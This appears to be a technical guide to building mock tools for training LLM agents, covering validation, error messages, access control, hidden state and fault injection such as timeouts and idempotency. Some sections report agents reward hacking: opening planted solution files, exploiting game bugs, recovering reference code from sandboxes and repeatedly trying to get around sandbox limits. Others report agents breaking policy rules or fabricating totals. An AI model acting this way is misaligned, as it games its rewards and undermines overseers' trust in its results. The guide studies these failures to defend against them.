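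Leniency was the simulator's least common mistake. Of its wrong replies, 10% missed a violation, 58% refused a valid call, and the rest had the right status but the wrong contents. Castellani and colleagues prefer false refusals to false acceptances, because a false refusal triggers another attempt at the reply, while a false acceptance enters the training data unnoticed. But a false refusal triggers another attempt only if the judge catches it. Otherwise, the agent learns to change a call that was valid.

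They also ran their simulator on 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools are ordinary programs. The simulator's replies matched the programs' replies in 151 of 161 calls, and most of the mismatches occurred because the two ran their checks in different orders. When a call breaks two rules, the reply usually reports only one, so a mock should run its checks in the same order as the real service.

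After training on these tools, small Qwen3 models improved on every benchmark the team tried. The team didn't train on a version of the tools without parameter validation, so it's unclear whether validation contributed to the gains.

### If the model can only write valid calls

Constrained decoding can prevent shape errors altogether by blocking any token that would break the schema while the model is writing its call. The agent then cannot put text where the schema requires a number, but the mock may still need to validate the arguments.

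Schema validation checks the shape of the arguments and any value rules in the schema. But it can't reject a refund of 450000 cents on a $45 order, because Dusseault and colleagues' draft forbids a validator from considering anything except the schema and the input. A search whose end date precedes its start date also passes, because each date is valid on its own.

Constrained decoding also inherits the schema's loose defaults. dottxt, which sells constrained-decoding software, warns in *additional properties* that a model may add a helpful-looking "notes" field unless the schema forbids extras. A format constraint can also hide what the agent doesn't know. An agent that hasn't looked up the order number still has to write a letter and three digits to satisfy the schema, and it may well invent them.

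A developer who will use constrained decoding in deployment should use it in training too. The shape check adds almost no overhead, so it's worth keeping in case the agent is ever deployed on a system without constrained decoding.

### Why tolerated errors last

Internet engineers debated whether to accept malformed input long before language models. They used to follow the robustness principle: "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue that being liberal in what you accept does damage over time.

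When a receiver accepts a faulty message, the sender's developers see no sign of the fault, so they ship it. Other developers then build software that has to work with theirs, and eventually every new receiver must accept the fault too. Thomson and Schinazi describe two stable outcomes. Faulty senders fail at once and get repaired if most receivers are strict, but they survive if most are lenient, and new receivers then have to accept their faults.

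A receiver's own quirks can become permanent in the same way. Some widely used servers dropped a secure connection if the client's opening message ended with an empty extension. Although the servers were at fault, clients had to arrange their messages to avoid this.

A policy's first tool calls go to a mock. If the mock accepts amounts as text, the policy can keep sending them that way, and it will adapt to any other quirks the mock has. A team can pass these habits on to its next model by saving successful rollouts as examples, even though there are no other developers to spread them.

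Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that somebody can update. Strictness is unusually easy in training because the policy changes with every update and nobody has to ask another company for a fix. A payment service with thousands of long-standing customers is in a much harder position and may have good reasons to keep accepting their mistakes.

### As strict as the deployed tool

There is a decent case for tolerance, and Thomson and Schinazi make some of it themselves. Flexible input makes HTML accessible to non-experts. The rules for BGP, which routers use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset the whole connection after an invalid update. Many operators' routers did something milder, such as dropping only the affected route, and a later standard adopted and exactly defined the milder behaviour. The Architecture Board did not approve the document unanimously,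 because some engineers doubted that the advice applied everywhere. dottxt notes that some arguments, such as a container for extra metadata, should accept names that nobody listed in advance.

A mock should be exactly as strict as the real service, including any code between the agent and the payment processor. If the shop's deployed tool uses Pydantic's defaults, it will convert the string "4500" to the number 4500 before calling Stripe, and the mock should do the same. The shop could also make both stricter. A developer can find out how strict the deployed tool is by sending it bad calls in a test environment and recording the responses.

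When the real tool's behavior can't be checked, it is fairly safe for the mock to be strict about the form of arguments, but riskier for it to be strict about preconditions. If the mock rejects amounts sent as text and the real tool would have accepted them, the agent learns to send numbers, which both accept, so little harm is done. But if the mock rejects a second refund on any order, while the real service allows several partial refunds up to the price, the agent learns a false fact about the business. It may then tell a customer who has had $20 back on a $45 order that the remaining $25 can't be refunded.

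### What the error should contain

An error message should identify the rejected argument and the rule it broke. Thomson and Schinazi recommend explicit errors that help whoever made the mistake fix it, and they credit the error messages in QUIC, a protocol for web traffic, with improving the software that uses it.

Real tools often give limited information about errors. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) cites an audit by Mehan of Model Context Protocol servers. Structured fields in the servers' replies flagged 18 of 21 deliberately caused failures but never gave a cause or a remedy.

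The developer of a mock has to choose how much detail an error message gives. The refund tool now returns "The amount is greater than what is left to refund," but it could add "2500 cents are left." The longer message would help an agent recover faster and might speed up training. But the agent would never need to call `get_order` to find the balance, and it would lack that skill in deployment if the real service's error message doesn't include the balance.

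### Helpful errors, then real ones

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, tried to get the benefit of helpful errors without making agents dependent on them. They trained agents on 400 multi-turn tasks from BFCL, tested them on another 400, and rewrote the environment's error messages. When an agent tried to book a flight with an invalid airport code, the original environment returned "No available route", and the new one returned an error identifying the code as invalid. When an agent gave a full path to a command for deleting files, the original could return an error that the file was missing. The new error made clear that the command takes only a name.

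Training had four stages. The first rewarded correct format and valid arguments, whether or not the agent completed the task. The second used basic tasks with the helpful errors. The third added harder tasks, in which the user leaves out a detail, a necessary tool is missing, or the agent has to search through a lot of irrelevant data. The fourth kept all these tasks but restored the original errors.

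Here are the average scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. GRPO is the usual name for comparing each rollout with the rest of its group.

| Training | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.00 |
| GRPO on all the tasks at once | 17.42 |
| Stage 1: valid calls | 15.50 |
| Stage 2: basic tasks, helpful errors | 25.83 |
| Stage 3: all tasks, helpful errors | 32.00 |
| Stage 4: all tasks, original errors | 36.92 |

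The agent trained in stages did more than twice as well as the one trained with plain GRPO, but the stages and the error messages both contributed to the gain. In a separate comparison that changed only the messages, the helpful ones added over 20 points on tasks with a missing detail or a missing tool. That is a large effect for a change in wording, but the team tested it on only one model.

The last stage added almost five points. This may be because the agent had come to rely on the hints and needed practice without them, or just because it trained for longer. The team didn't continue stage 3 for the same length of time, so it's hard to tell which.

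Three other models, all versions of Llama-3.1-8B, also improved. On benchmarks not used in training, eight of their nine average scores rose. The exception was one model's score on a memory test, which fell from 22.80% to 19.57%.

The original messages in both examples were misleading, which is worse than being terse. "No available route" implies that the airport exists, and a missing-file error is wrong when the file is there. Replacing a misleading error with an accurate one may make the mock more realistic, if the real service reports the error accurately. The difficult trade-off is whether to add hints that no real service would give.

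### Practising from the point of failure

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used errors more directly in *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (2026). In ordinary GRPO, a failed call lowers the reward, which discourages that call but doesn't teach the policy what to do next.

Their method starts with a normal group of eight rollouts and a normal update. It then attaches an error message to each failed call. For broken formats, the message comes from fixed rules. For other mistakes, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model generates it from the failed call and the correct one. The policy then makes eight new attempts, starting from the conversation so far, the failed call and the error. The method scores these attempts against one another and updates the policy again. It uses the most recent failures first so that the training matches the policy's current mistakes.

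Returning an error for invalid arguments could help with groups in which every rollout fails. A policy that writes a valid refund request 1% of the time gets a group with both successes and failures only about 8% of the time. If it succeeds 30% of the time after reading an error, that figure rises to about 94%.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 on 630 examples and tested them on the multi-turn part of BFCL v4. They also tried replacing every error with one generic message, which told the agent to check its format, function name and arguments.

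| Model | GRPO (%) | New method, generic error (%) | New method, specific errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.12 | 17.75 | 20.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.38 | 37.25 | 40.87 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.75 | 44.00 | 46.75 |

Specific error messages account for most of the improvement. If this test has 800 tasks, as version 3 did, the 8-billion-parameter model solved ten more tasks with the generic message and another 22 with specific messages. The ten-task gain could easily be noise.

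Most of that model's improvement came from recovering from errors. Its success rate on tasks where it made an error rose by an average of 5.7 points, while its success rate without errors rose by 1.75 points. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the result, since plain GRPO scored 41.75% and the new method 46.75% with 432 updates each. The 8-billion-parameter model also improved over GRPO on every part of τ-bench and τ²-bench, although another variant of GRPO beat it on two of the five parts.

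In a file-management task, for example, the untrained model repeated invalid commands until the conversation broke down. The GRPO model noticed the error but invented an argument the command doesn't have. The model trained from its failures searched for the file and then tried again.

An error message written by a model that has read the right answer might give that answer away. Two people checked 100 of the messages and judged 96% of them free of leaks. But the paper's example of an acceptable message, that a parameter "expects value OPEN", seems to reveal the answer. A real service might return the same message if OPEN were the only permitted value, so it isn't always clear what counts as a leak.

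A bigger difference from real services is that the method treats any departure from the reference call as an error. Suppose a customer asks for $20 back and the agent refunds $45. Stripe would accept that, and so should the mock, because the request is valid and the order table doesn't record how much the customer asked for. Zhang and colleagues' simulator would return an error. This is useful coaching, and the benchmark scores suggest that the benefit carries over to tests without it. But it belongs in the training procedure rather than in `issue_refund`, where an agent could learn to rely on a warning that real services don't give.

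### Where the error appears

How well an agent responds to an error message can depend on where the message appears. Woo and colleagues tested this on 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, without training them. When the error was in the tool's reply, as is usual, and named the value to change, five of the first six models corrected the call in only 2–80% of cases. The researchers then removed the failed call and restated the error as a note in the user's message. The same five models responded correctly almost every time, even without advice on what to do.

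Removing the failed call made Llama-3.3-70B much less likely to stop after errors it couldn't fix. It normally stopped after 95% of them, but only 2% when a note telling it to stop replaced the failed call. When the researchers kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message after it, the model stopped after 100%. A smaller Llama model had the same problem with the call removed, and never stopped in 60 attempts even when told not to call any tool again. The new message was not the best arrangement for every model. In invented scenarios, models outside the Llama family did about equally well on average with either arrangement. On failures from real coding sessions, though, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters responded correctly 57.8% of the time with the failed call kept and 45.6% with it removed. The gap for a second Qwen model was smaller and could easily be chance.

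Building the new-message arrangement into the software that runs the model raised success on explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It had no measurable effect on another benchmark. A rival program that put its advice inside the tool's reply, but always had the exact fault type, scored 17–19 points higher than this software on ToolMaze. Accurate information about the fault may therefore matter more than where the advice appears, although the two programs also differed in other ways.

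The evidence on the wording of error messages is mixed too. Woo and colleagues cite two experiments. In one, by Ray and Goyal, listing the permitted alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50. In the other, by Prokopiou and colleagues, raw database errors worked about as well as more carefully explained ones.

It is safest for a mock to deliver errors exactly as the deployed software will. If the shop's agent will see rejections inside the tool's reply, with an error flag set, it should see them there in training. An agent trained on errors sent as separate user messages might be worse at noticing them in the tool's reply, though nobody has tested this. If the developer uses more helpful error messages early in training, the last stage and every test should use the real service's wording.

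## Enforcing access and hiding internal state

The refund tool now rejects malformed arguments and impossible refunds, but it accepts a valid request from anyone. An agent chatting with customer C8 can refund order A100, which belongs to customer C7. Fixing this takes three separate controls. Authentication establishes who is calling, authorization determines what that caller may do, and an information boundary limits what the caller may see. Here the caller is the customer, and the agent acts on the customer's behalf.

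### Who is calling

The mock has no sign-in, so an agent can complete a refund for anyone who types an order number. The smallest repair is a function that checks the customer's details and returns a session token, a random string that the agent sends with every later call:

```python
import secrets

CUSTOMERS = {"ana@example.com": {"id": "C7", "code": "4821"}}
SESSIONS = {}              # token: (customer, time of expiry)
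CLOCK = {"now": 0}         # simulated seconds

def sign_in(email, code):
    person = CUSTOMERS.get(email)
    if person is None or person["code"] != code:
        return refuse("code", "Wrong email or code.")
    token = secrets.token_hex(8)
    SESSIONS[token] = (person["id"], CLOCK["now"] + 900)
    return {"token": token}

def caller(token):
    customer, expiry = SESSIONS.get(token, (None, 0))
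    return customer if CLOCK["now"] < expiry else None
```

The `RefundRequest` class also gets a new field, `token: str`, so a call without a token now fails the shape check.

The developer's code moves the simulated clock forward by 30 seconds at each tool call, so a session lasts about 30 calls. With a real clock, some rollouts would fail just because the training servers were slow. The developer can also make a session expire mid-task as a deliberate fault. The token has to be random because a policy could memorise a fixed one over thousands of rollouts and stop signing in. For the same reason, the sign-in codes should change from task to task.

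Before copying this design, a developer should check how the deployed agent gets its credentials. If the shop's own software attaches the token to each request, the agent never handles it, so the mock should also attach the token and leave it out of the schema.

### What the caller may do

With sign-in alone, C8 can still refund C7's order. These lines replace the tool's old check that the order exists:

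```python
    customer = caller(request.token)
    if customer is None:
        return refuse("token", "Sign in first.")

    order = ORDERS.get(request.order_id)
    if order is None or order["customer"] != customer:
        return refuse("order_id", "No such order.")
```

The checks that an order exists and belongs to the caller have to run before the checks on payment and balance. Otherwise, an error about the amount could reveal to C8 how much of C7's money is left to refund. The mock returns the same error message for somebody else's order as for one that doesn't exist, so a caller can't use it to find out which order numbers are real. If the real service words the two errors differently, the mock should do the same.

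*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), an environment in which coding agents build customer-service agents, includes a program with the same kind of check. According to a comment in the program's code, an order number "is not an identity credential".

A customer who owns an order may still not be entitled to everything they ask for. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a shop's rules allow refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. A customer who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send it there, although its prompt stated the rule. The refund tool in this example avoids the problem because it has no argument for where the money goes.

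### What the caller may see

Suppose the order table also has a fraud score for the shop's staff and a column called `expected_refund` for the grader. If `get_order` returns the whole row, the agent can copy the expected amount into its refund request and earn full reward without working anything out. The repair is to list the fields that the agent may see:

```python
VISIBLE = ("paid", "refunded", "currency")

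def get_order(token, order_id):
    customer = caller(token)
    if customer is None:
        return refuse("token", "Sign in first.")
    order = ORDERS.get(order_id)
    if order is None or order["customer"] != customer:
        return refuse("order_id", "No such order.")
    return {field: order[field] for field in VISIBLE}
```

Listing the visible fields is safer than deleting the secret ones, because fields added later will stay hidden. Keeping the grader's column out of the order table would be even better. A reply can also contain too little information. `issue_refund` still returns only `{"status": "success"}`, but it should return the refund record that the payment company would.

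With all three repairs in place, the tools respond like this:

| Call | Reply |
|---|---|
| Refund A100 without a token | Field required |
| Refund A100 with an invented token | Sign in first. |
| Refund A100, signed in as C8 | No such order. |
| Look up A100, signed in as C7 | The amount paid, the amount refunded and the currency |
| Refund A100, signed in as C7 | Success |
| Look up A100 as C7 after the session has expired | Sign in first. |

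### Three designs for identity

Developers of agent environments have handled sign-in in very different ways:

| Environment | What the agent must do | If the agent skips it |
|---|---|---|
| CUA-Gym | Nothing | There is nothing to skip |
| AppWorld | Log in to each app and send its token with later calls | The app refuses protected calls |
| τ-bench | Find the customer's account first, according to a written policy | The tools work anyway |

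*CUA-Gym* trains agents that operate applications through the screen. It removes every form of sign-in from its 94 mock web applications. In the Slack mock, a task can require the agent to send a message as a particular user, which the agent does by switching to that user. The mocks have session identifiers, but these keep parallel rollouts from changing each other's data and don't identify the user.

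The developers avoided real websites partly because logins make tasks harder to set up, inspect and reset. A mock can still have sign-in, because a developer can reset its sessions along with everything else. Leaving out sign-in evidently didn't prevent agents trained on CUA-Gym from learning to use websites. On WebArena, a separate browser benchmark, the smaller model's score rose from 40.8% to 44.5% and the larger one's from 54.0% to 56.0%.

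AppWorld is a benchmark of mock consumer apps, most of whose functions require a login. According to *DAEDALUS* (2026), which uses AppWorld to test agents, the agent gets the user's passwords from a "supervisor" app and logs in to each app it needs. It must then include that app's access token in every protected call. An agent trained this way practises choosing the right account and keeping track of several tokens.

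The agent also learns that it can get all the user's passwords with one call, which few real users would want. A prompt in *DRACO* (2026), which trains agents on AppWorld, includes a worked example in which the agent's final answer is the user's Spotify password. AppWorld is also weaker on authorization than on authentication. Li and colleagues, who built the ClawsBench office mocks, note that it leaves out access limited to particular channels and inherited permissions, such as a file being private because its folder is.

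In τ-bench, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) use a written retail policy to require that the agent first identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code. The tools don't enforce this rule. The exchange tool takes an order, the items and a payment method, but nothing that identifies the person making the request, so its code can't verify that the agent made the check.

Kamath and colleagues saw this happen when a simulated customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a digital camera. The agent looked up the order without identifying her, and the tool returned the order's details, which the agent passed on to her. This happened even though the researchers had set up DynaGuard, a separate model that checks an agent's output against the policy.

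τ-bench's grader doesn't catch the omission either, because it checks only the final database and any information the agent had to give the customer. The order really was Sofia Li's, so an agent that skipped the check and completed the return could score as well as one that followed the policy. In training, both would get the same reward, and a limit on turns would favour skipping.

One reason to leave such a rule unenforced in a benchmark is that a refusal from the tool reminds the agent of the rule, so the test no longer shows whether the agent would have followed it unprompted. Another is that some companies give their staff tools that open any customer's record, and a mock of those tools should do the same. If the mock doesn't enforce the rule, the grader needs to check the call log and fail any rollout that looks up an order before identifying the customer.

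### Turning a written rule into a check

Other researchers have converted τ-bench's policies into code that approves or blocks each tool call. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the retail policy, including the rule that the customer must be authenticated and own the order, in only 97 lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs.

Access rules can easily block too much. *NOMOS* (2026) describes an automatic conversion of the identity rule that at first blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two tools for authenticating customers. No agent could have started. A later check caught the error and exempted those two tools. The retail rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) also exempt the calculator and transfers to a human. If an agent authenticates two customers in one conversation, these rules let it act only for the first.

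Enforcement needn't make agents less useful. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.4% and GPT-5 83.7% on policy conformance without enforcement. When the software blocked each forbidden call and had the model generate another, both scored 100%. The share of tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Some of that gain may come from how completion was defined, since a task completed by breaking a rule didn't count. These figures cover all the rules tested, so they don't show how often the models skipped the identity check.

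### Whether sign-in is worth the steps

Signing in takes up calls that an agent could use for the task. One sign-in per rollout adds 800 calls to the earlier batch of 800 rollouts and 8,000 calls, and tasks that involve several services can require more. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits AppWorld training rollouts to 30 turns and 32,000 tokens of context. A task that uses three apps needs one call to get the passwords and three to log in, which would use 13% of the turns if the agent made one call per turn.

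However, AppWorld agents write Python, so they can log in to several apps in one turn, as a prompt in *PORA* (2026) recommends. The same prompt warns the agent never to retype a password, presumably because models make mistakes when they copy random characters. A human user would rarely have this problem, and an agent can practise avoiding it only in an environment with passwords.

ClawEnvKit does not consider authentication a core skill, which is fair for a refund agent whose software attaches the token automatically. For an agent that has to log in itself, Agent World Model is probably closer to the truth in calling access-control training a prerequisite for production. None of these studies trained the same agent with and without login, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

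A reasonable compromise is to start most rollouts with a valid session and make the agent sign in for the rest. If a fifth of the tasks start signed out, the batch contains 160 rollouts with sign-in practice and needs only 2% more calls. All eight rollouts of a task should start the same way. One fifth is a guess, and the fraction should be higher if the agent often gets sign-in wrong.

This argument applies only to authentication. Checking who owns an order and filtering a reply add no calls for an agent that follows the rules, so avoiding extra calls is no reason to leave them out.

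### Internals an agent can find

A developer can filter every tool reply and still leave the answer somewhere else. Agents that write code or use a terminal often share a machine with the mock's files, and even an agent with only a few tools can learn too much from an error. Here are some ways the refund mock could expose its internals:

| What is exposed | Refund example | What the agent can skip |
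|---|---|---|
| An identifier the agent should look up | An error that lists the valid order numbers | Asking the customer or searching past orders |
| Seed data, the records loaded before each task | The order table in a readable file | Signing in and calling `get_order` |
| An answer file | The grader's expected order table | Working out the amount |
| A debug field | A crash report that includes the whole order | Looking up the balance |
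| A reference solution | A script that the developer used to test the task | The whole task |

Each *CUA-Gym* mock has an interface that developers use to load a task's data and that the grader uses to read what has changed. This interface is served from the same web address as the application, so an agent that found it could in principle change the stored data without using the application. A developer can prevent this by putting the interface on an address that the agent's machine can't reach, or by requiring a password that only the grader has.

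In ClawsBench, the agent runs with reduced privileges and only the machine's administrator account can open the task files. Even so, Li and colleagues list repeated attempts to get around the sandbox among eight recurring patterns of unsafe behaviour. Permissions are worth setting, but keeping the answer file on a different machine is safer.

### Planting leaks on purpose

A developer who removes every known leak can't tell whether the agent would have used one. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted leaks and recorded each use. Language models played text games such as Wordle and could explore a simulated file system. Some games came with a hidden file containing the solution, or with source code that had an exploitable bug. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions and another let the model insert text into the opponent's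 input. Detection was automatic, and the models couldn't see the detection code.

The researchers tested 12 models in runs of three games. The hack rate is the percentage of runs in which a model used the leak at least once.

| Planted leak | Average hack rate (%) | Range across models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden solution | 12.7 | 0–56.3 |
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8 | 8–50 |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5 | 0–60 |
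| Editing the opponent's input | 3.8 | 0–31.4 |

A model's hack rate for one kind of leak poorly predicted its rate for another. GPT-5.4, for example, never opened the hidden solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. Opening the file counted as a hack whatever the model did next, so hack rates for the hidden file may include some innocent exploration.

In further experiments with five of the models, most used the leaks more often as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced the rate for every model but didn't bring it to zero. In a series of Wordle games with persistent memory, a model that had used the hidden solution once almost always used it again. Telling the refund agent in its prompt to ignore the grader's files is therefore weak protection.

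The same method would work for the refund mock. The developer could plant a fake answer file and flag every rollout that opens it. Roth and colleagues only measured behaviour, and the game's scoring still counted wins that used a leak. In training, that scoring would teach the agent to look for leaks, so a flagged rollout should get a reward of zero. The developer should also keep some kinds of planted leak out of training and use them for testing, because an agent that has learned to avoid one file may still open others.

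### Reference code recovered during training

Accidental leaks can affect a large share of training. *MACO-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained 27-billion-parameter models on office, terminal and programming tasks. In one environment, CodeWorld, the agent had to add features to existing software and earned a reward only if all required tests passed. The finished code was sometimes still on the machine, in build output, package archives or spare copies of the project. In other programming tasks, the project's version history contained the fix.

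In one early run, the agent recovered reference code in 12.33% of all CodeWorld rollouts and in 42.84% of those that earned a reward. A rollout that recovered code was therefore about five times as likely to earn a reward as one that didn't, so more than two in five rewarded rollouts taught the agent something other than, or in addition to, building the feature.

The difficulty of the tasks probably made this worse. When the researchers screened the CodeWorld tasks with another model, it failed all eight attempts on about 83% of them. On a task like that, a rollout that finds the reference code may be the only one in its group of eight to succeed, which gives it the largest possible advantage. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that models use leaks more on harder games.

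Zhang and colleagues removed the version history that exposed fixes, the build output, the installed copies of the projects and the duplicate source directories. They also isolated the test files and restored the originals before grading, so an agent couldn't pass by changing the tests. To look for leaks these repairs don't cover, a developer can search the sandbox for distinctive lines from each reference solution before training, and then read a sample of successful rollouts on the hardest tasks.

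### A checklist for replies and sandboxes

A tool reply may reveal:

- the fields that the real service returns to this caller, and no others
- errors in the real service's wording, without crash reports or the mock's own code
- identifiers that the agent has looked up or that the real service would supply
- another customer's data only if the deployed tool would also show it

The sandbox may reveal:

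- the files and programs that the deployed agent would have
- version history, caches and build output only after the developer has searched them for the solution
- planted leaks, if the software flags every use and gives that rollout no reward
- nothing that belongs to the grader or the task's set-up, including seed data, expected results and the interface for changing stored data

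## Choosing which failures the mock should produce

The refund tool now rejects bad arguments and other customers' requests, but a valid request from the right customer always succeeds. A real payment company sometimes fails to process valid requests. To imitate this, a developer adds fault injection, which is code that makes a tool fail on purpose. The fault model is the developer's set of decisions about what fails, when and for how long.

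### Six choices

| Choice | Question | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | What goes wrong? | The request times out |
| Trigger | Which call does it hit? | The first refund request for order A100 |
| Probability | How often does it happen? | In one task out of 20 |
| Persistence | What happens if the agent tries again? | The second attempt works |
| Visibility | Does the agent get an error message? | Yes |
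| Effect on data | What changes in the stored records? | The refund goes through anyway |

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault injector that sets each fault's type, persistence and affected calls separately, so a developer can turn a one-off timeout into a permanent one by changing a single setting.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) classifies failures by visibility, distinguishing loud failures, which return an error message, from quiet ones, which return plausible but wrong or incomplete data. The paper's quiet fault changes a number by 20–60%, drops an item from a list or replaces a field. The stored data stays correct and the fault occurs only once, so an agent that repeats the look-up gets the right answer.

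A fault's trigger has to match a call that the agent makes. Kraishan attached two of his faults, a missing tool and a renamed argument, to tools from each task's reference solution, but these faults still fired in only 71% and 74% of trials. The trigger also shouldn't fire on calls that would have failed anyway. LIMBO, a test environment of six simulated services described in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), returns the real error for an invalid request and saves the fault for the next matching call.

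### A catalogue of faults

| Fault | Sample reply | Right response | Tempting wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout on a look-up | `Request timed out.` | Repeat the look-up, which changes nothing | Rely on the customer's memory of the price |
| Rate limit | `429 Too Many Requests`, `Retry-After: 120` | Wait two minutes, then resend | Resend at once |
| Brief outage | `503 Service Unavailable` | Wait and retry a few times, then report the outage | Retry until the turns run out |
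| Server error on a refund | `500 Internal Server Error` | Check whether the refund went through | Assume that it failed |
| Expired credentials | `401 Sign in first.` | Sign in again and resend | Resend with the old token |
| Changed schema | `400 Unknown field: amount. Expected: amount_cents.` | Resend the same value under the new name | Leave the field out |
| Stale data | `{"refunded": 0, "as_of": "09:00"}`, after a refund at 09:10 | Look for a newer record | Refund the customer again |
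| Truncated data | A list of 50 refunds with `"total": 73` | Fetch the other 23 | Add up the 50 |
| Partial success | `{"refunded": ["A100"], "failed": ["A103"]}` | Deal with A103 only | Resend both |

The refund mock already produces one of these, because its sessions expire. Rate limits are harder to mock because the simulated clock moves forward by 30 seconds at each tool call, so an agent told to wait 30 seconds could resend at once and succeed. The required wait has to be longer than 30 seconds, and the agent needs a way to wait. LIMBO provides a `wait` tool that moves its clock.

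The deployed software may handle some of these faults before the agent sees them. Many client libraries retry timeouts and server errors automatically. If the shop's library does, the mock should too, even though retrying can do harm. When Li added automatic retries to LIMBO, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

Quiet faults should leave a clue. In the table, the stale record has a timestamp and the truncated list has a total. Without a clue, even a perfect agent would get the wrong answer, and training would penalise it for a fault it couldn't detect. The clue can be easy to miss. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750.

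The right response to a failure also needs a stopping point. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Suresh Babu and Agrawal, 2026) has a table with one for each class of failure. After a timeout, for example, the software may retry with growing pauses, switch to an equivalent tool or plan around the broken one. It gives up or escalates if the timeouts continue or no substitute exists. A developer can use a similar table to write the reference solution for each faulted task.

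### The timeout that may have worked

Suppose customer C7 wants $20 back on order A100, which cost $45. The agent requests a refund of 2000 cents and receives "Request timed out." There are three possibilities:

- The request never arrived, so the customer has no refund.
- The payment company issued the refund, but its reply got lost.
- The request is still on its way and will take effect in a minute or two.

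The agent receives the same message each time. Here is the total refunded, in cents, under three ways of recovering:

| What happened | Resend at once | Check, and resend if the refund is missing | Resend with the same idempotency key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| The reply got lost | 4000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| The request is late | 4000 | 4000 | 2000 |

An idempotency key is a label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses for every retry. The service acts on each key at most once. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original reply.

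The shop's balance check doesn't prevent the double payment, because two $20 refunds fit within $45. The check would stop a second full refund of $45, but the agent would then read that the amount is more than what is left to refund, and could easily conclude that the customer got nothing.

In the last row, checking before resending fails because the agent checks too early. Li proves that no amount of checking can fix this without a limit on how late a request can take effect. Suppose an agent always completes the refund when the first request is lost, so it must resend within some time *T* of the timeout. Suppose look-ups lag behind the real data by λ. If the original request takes effect more than *T* + λ after the timeout, every look-up before the resend gives the same answer as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore resends, and the customer gets two refunds.

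If no request can take longer than Δ, the agent can wait for Δ + λ and then check. This works well when Δ is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds in LIMBO, software that waited 120 seconds before checking reached 99% exactly-once success. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited an hour reached only 84%. Idempotency keys, with software to attach them, reached 94% in about a minute and a half.

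*RetryBench* (2026) adds another possibility, that the refund has gone through but a later look-up doesn't show it yet. An empty result is then only weak evidence that the refund failed.

### Adding the key to the refund tool

LIMBO's billing service copies Stripe's rules. A repeated key with the same arguments returns the original reply, and a repeated key with different arguments gets an error. In the refund mock, `RefundRequest` gets an optional field, `idempotency_key: str | None = None`, and the function gets these lines:

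```python
SAVED = {}                        # (customer, key): (terms, reply)

    # inside issue_refund, after the check on who owns the order
    key = (customer, request.idempotency_key)
    terms = (request.order_id, request.amount, request.currency)
    if key in SAVED:
        earlier, reply = SAVED[key]
        if terms != earlier:
            return refuse("idempotency_key", "Key already used for another request.")
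        return reply

    # ... the checks on payment, currency and balance ...

    order["refunded"] += request.amount
    reply = {"status": "success"}
    if request.idempotency_key is not None:
        SAVED[key] = (terms, reply)
    return reply
```

The mock has to check the key before it checks the balance. Otherwise, retrying a full refund would return a balance error instead of the original success. The environment also has to clear the saved keys when it resets, or the next rollout could receive an old reply.

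A key protects the customer from duplicates only if the agent uses it on the first attempt and doesn't change it. In 432 retries of late requests in LIMBO, the agent reused its original key, and none produced a duplicate. Another 56 retries followed a first attempt without a key, and 68% of them produced duplicates. In two cases the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced duplicates.

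Software can attach the key instead. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's contents and a rounded time. The rounded time is a weak point because a retry just after it changes would get a new key, and two genuine $5 refunds on the same order within one period would share a key. It seems safer to create one key for each refund the customer asks for and store it until the refund is settled.

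A mock of a service that accepts no keys shouldn't accept them either. The best response to a possible late request may then be to tell a person that the outcome is uncertain. When a service does accept keys, they greatly reduce duplicates. Under LIMBO's original rules, which offer keys on only a few actions, four models produced duplicates in 61% of episodes with a late request. When every action that needed a key accepted one, the rate fell to 9%.

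### Making both kinds of timeout

Many fault injectors can't produce a lost reply, where the tool runs but the agent never receives the response. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) describes an injector that returns a timeout without running the tool, so the refund never happens and resending immediately is always right. An agent trained on refunds with that injector could learn to resend immediately after every timeout, which would pay a customer twice if the first refund had gone through.

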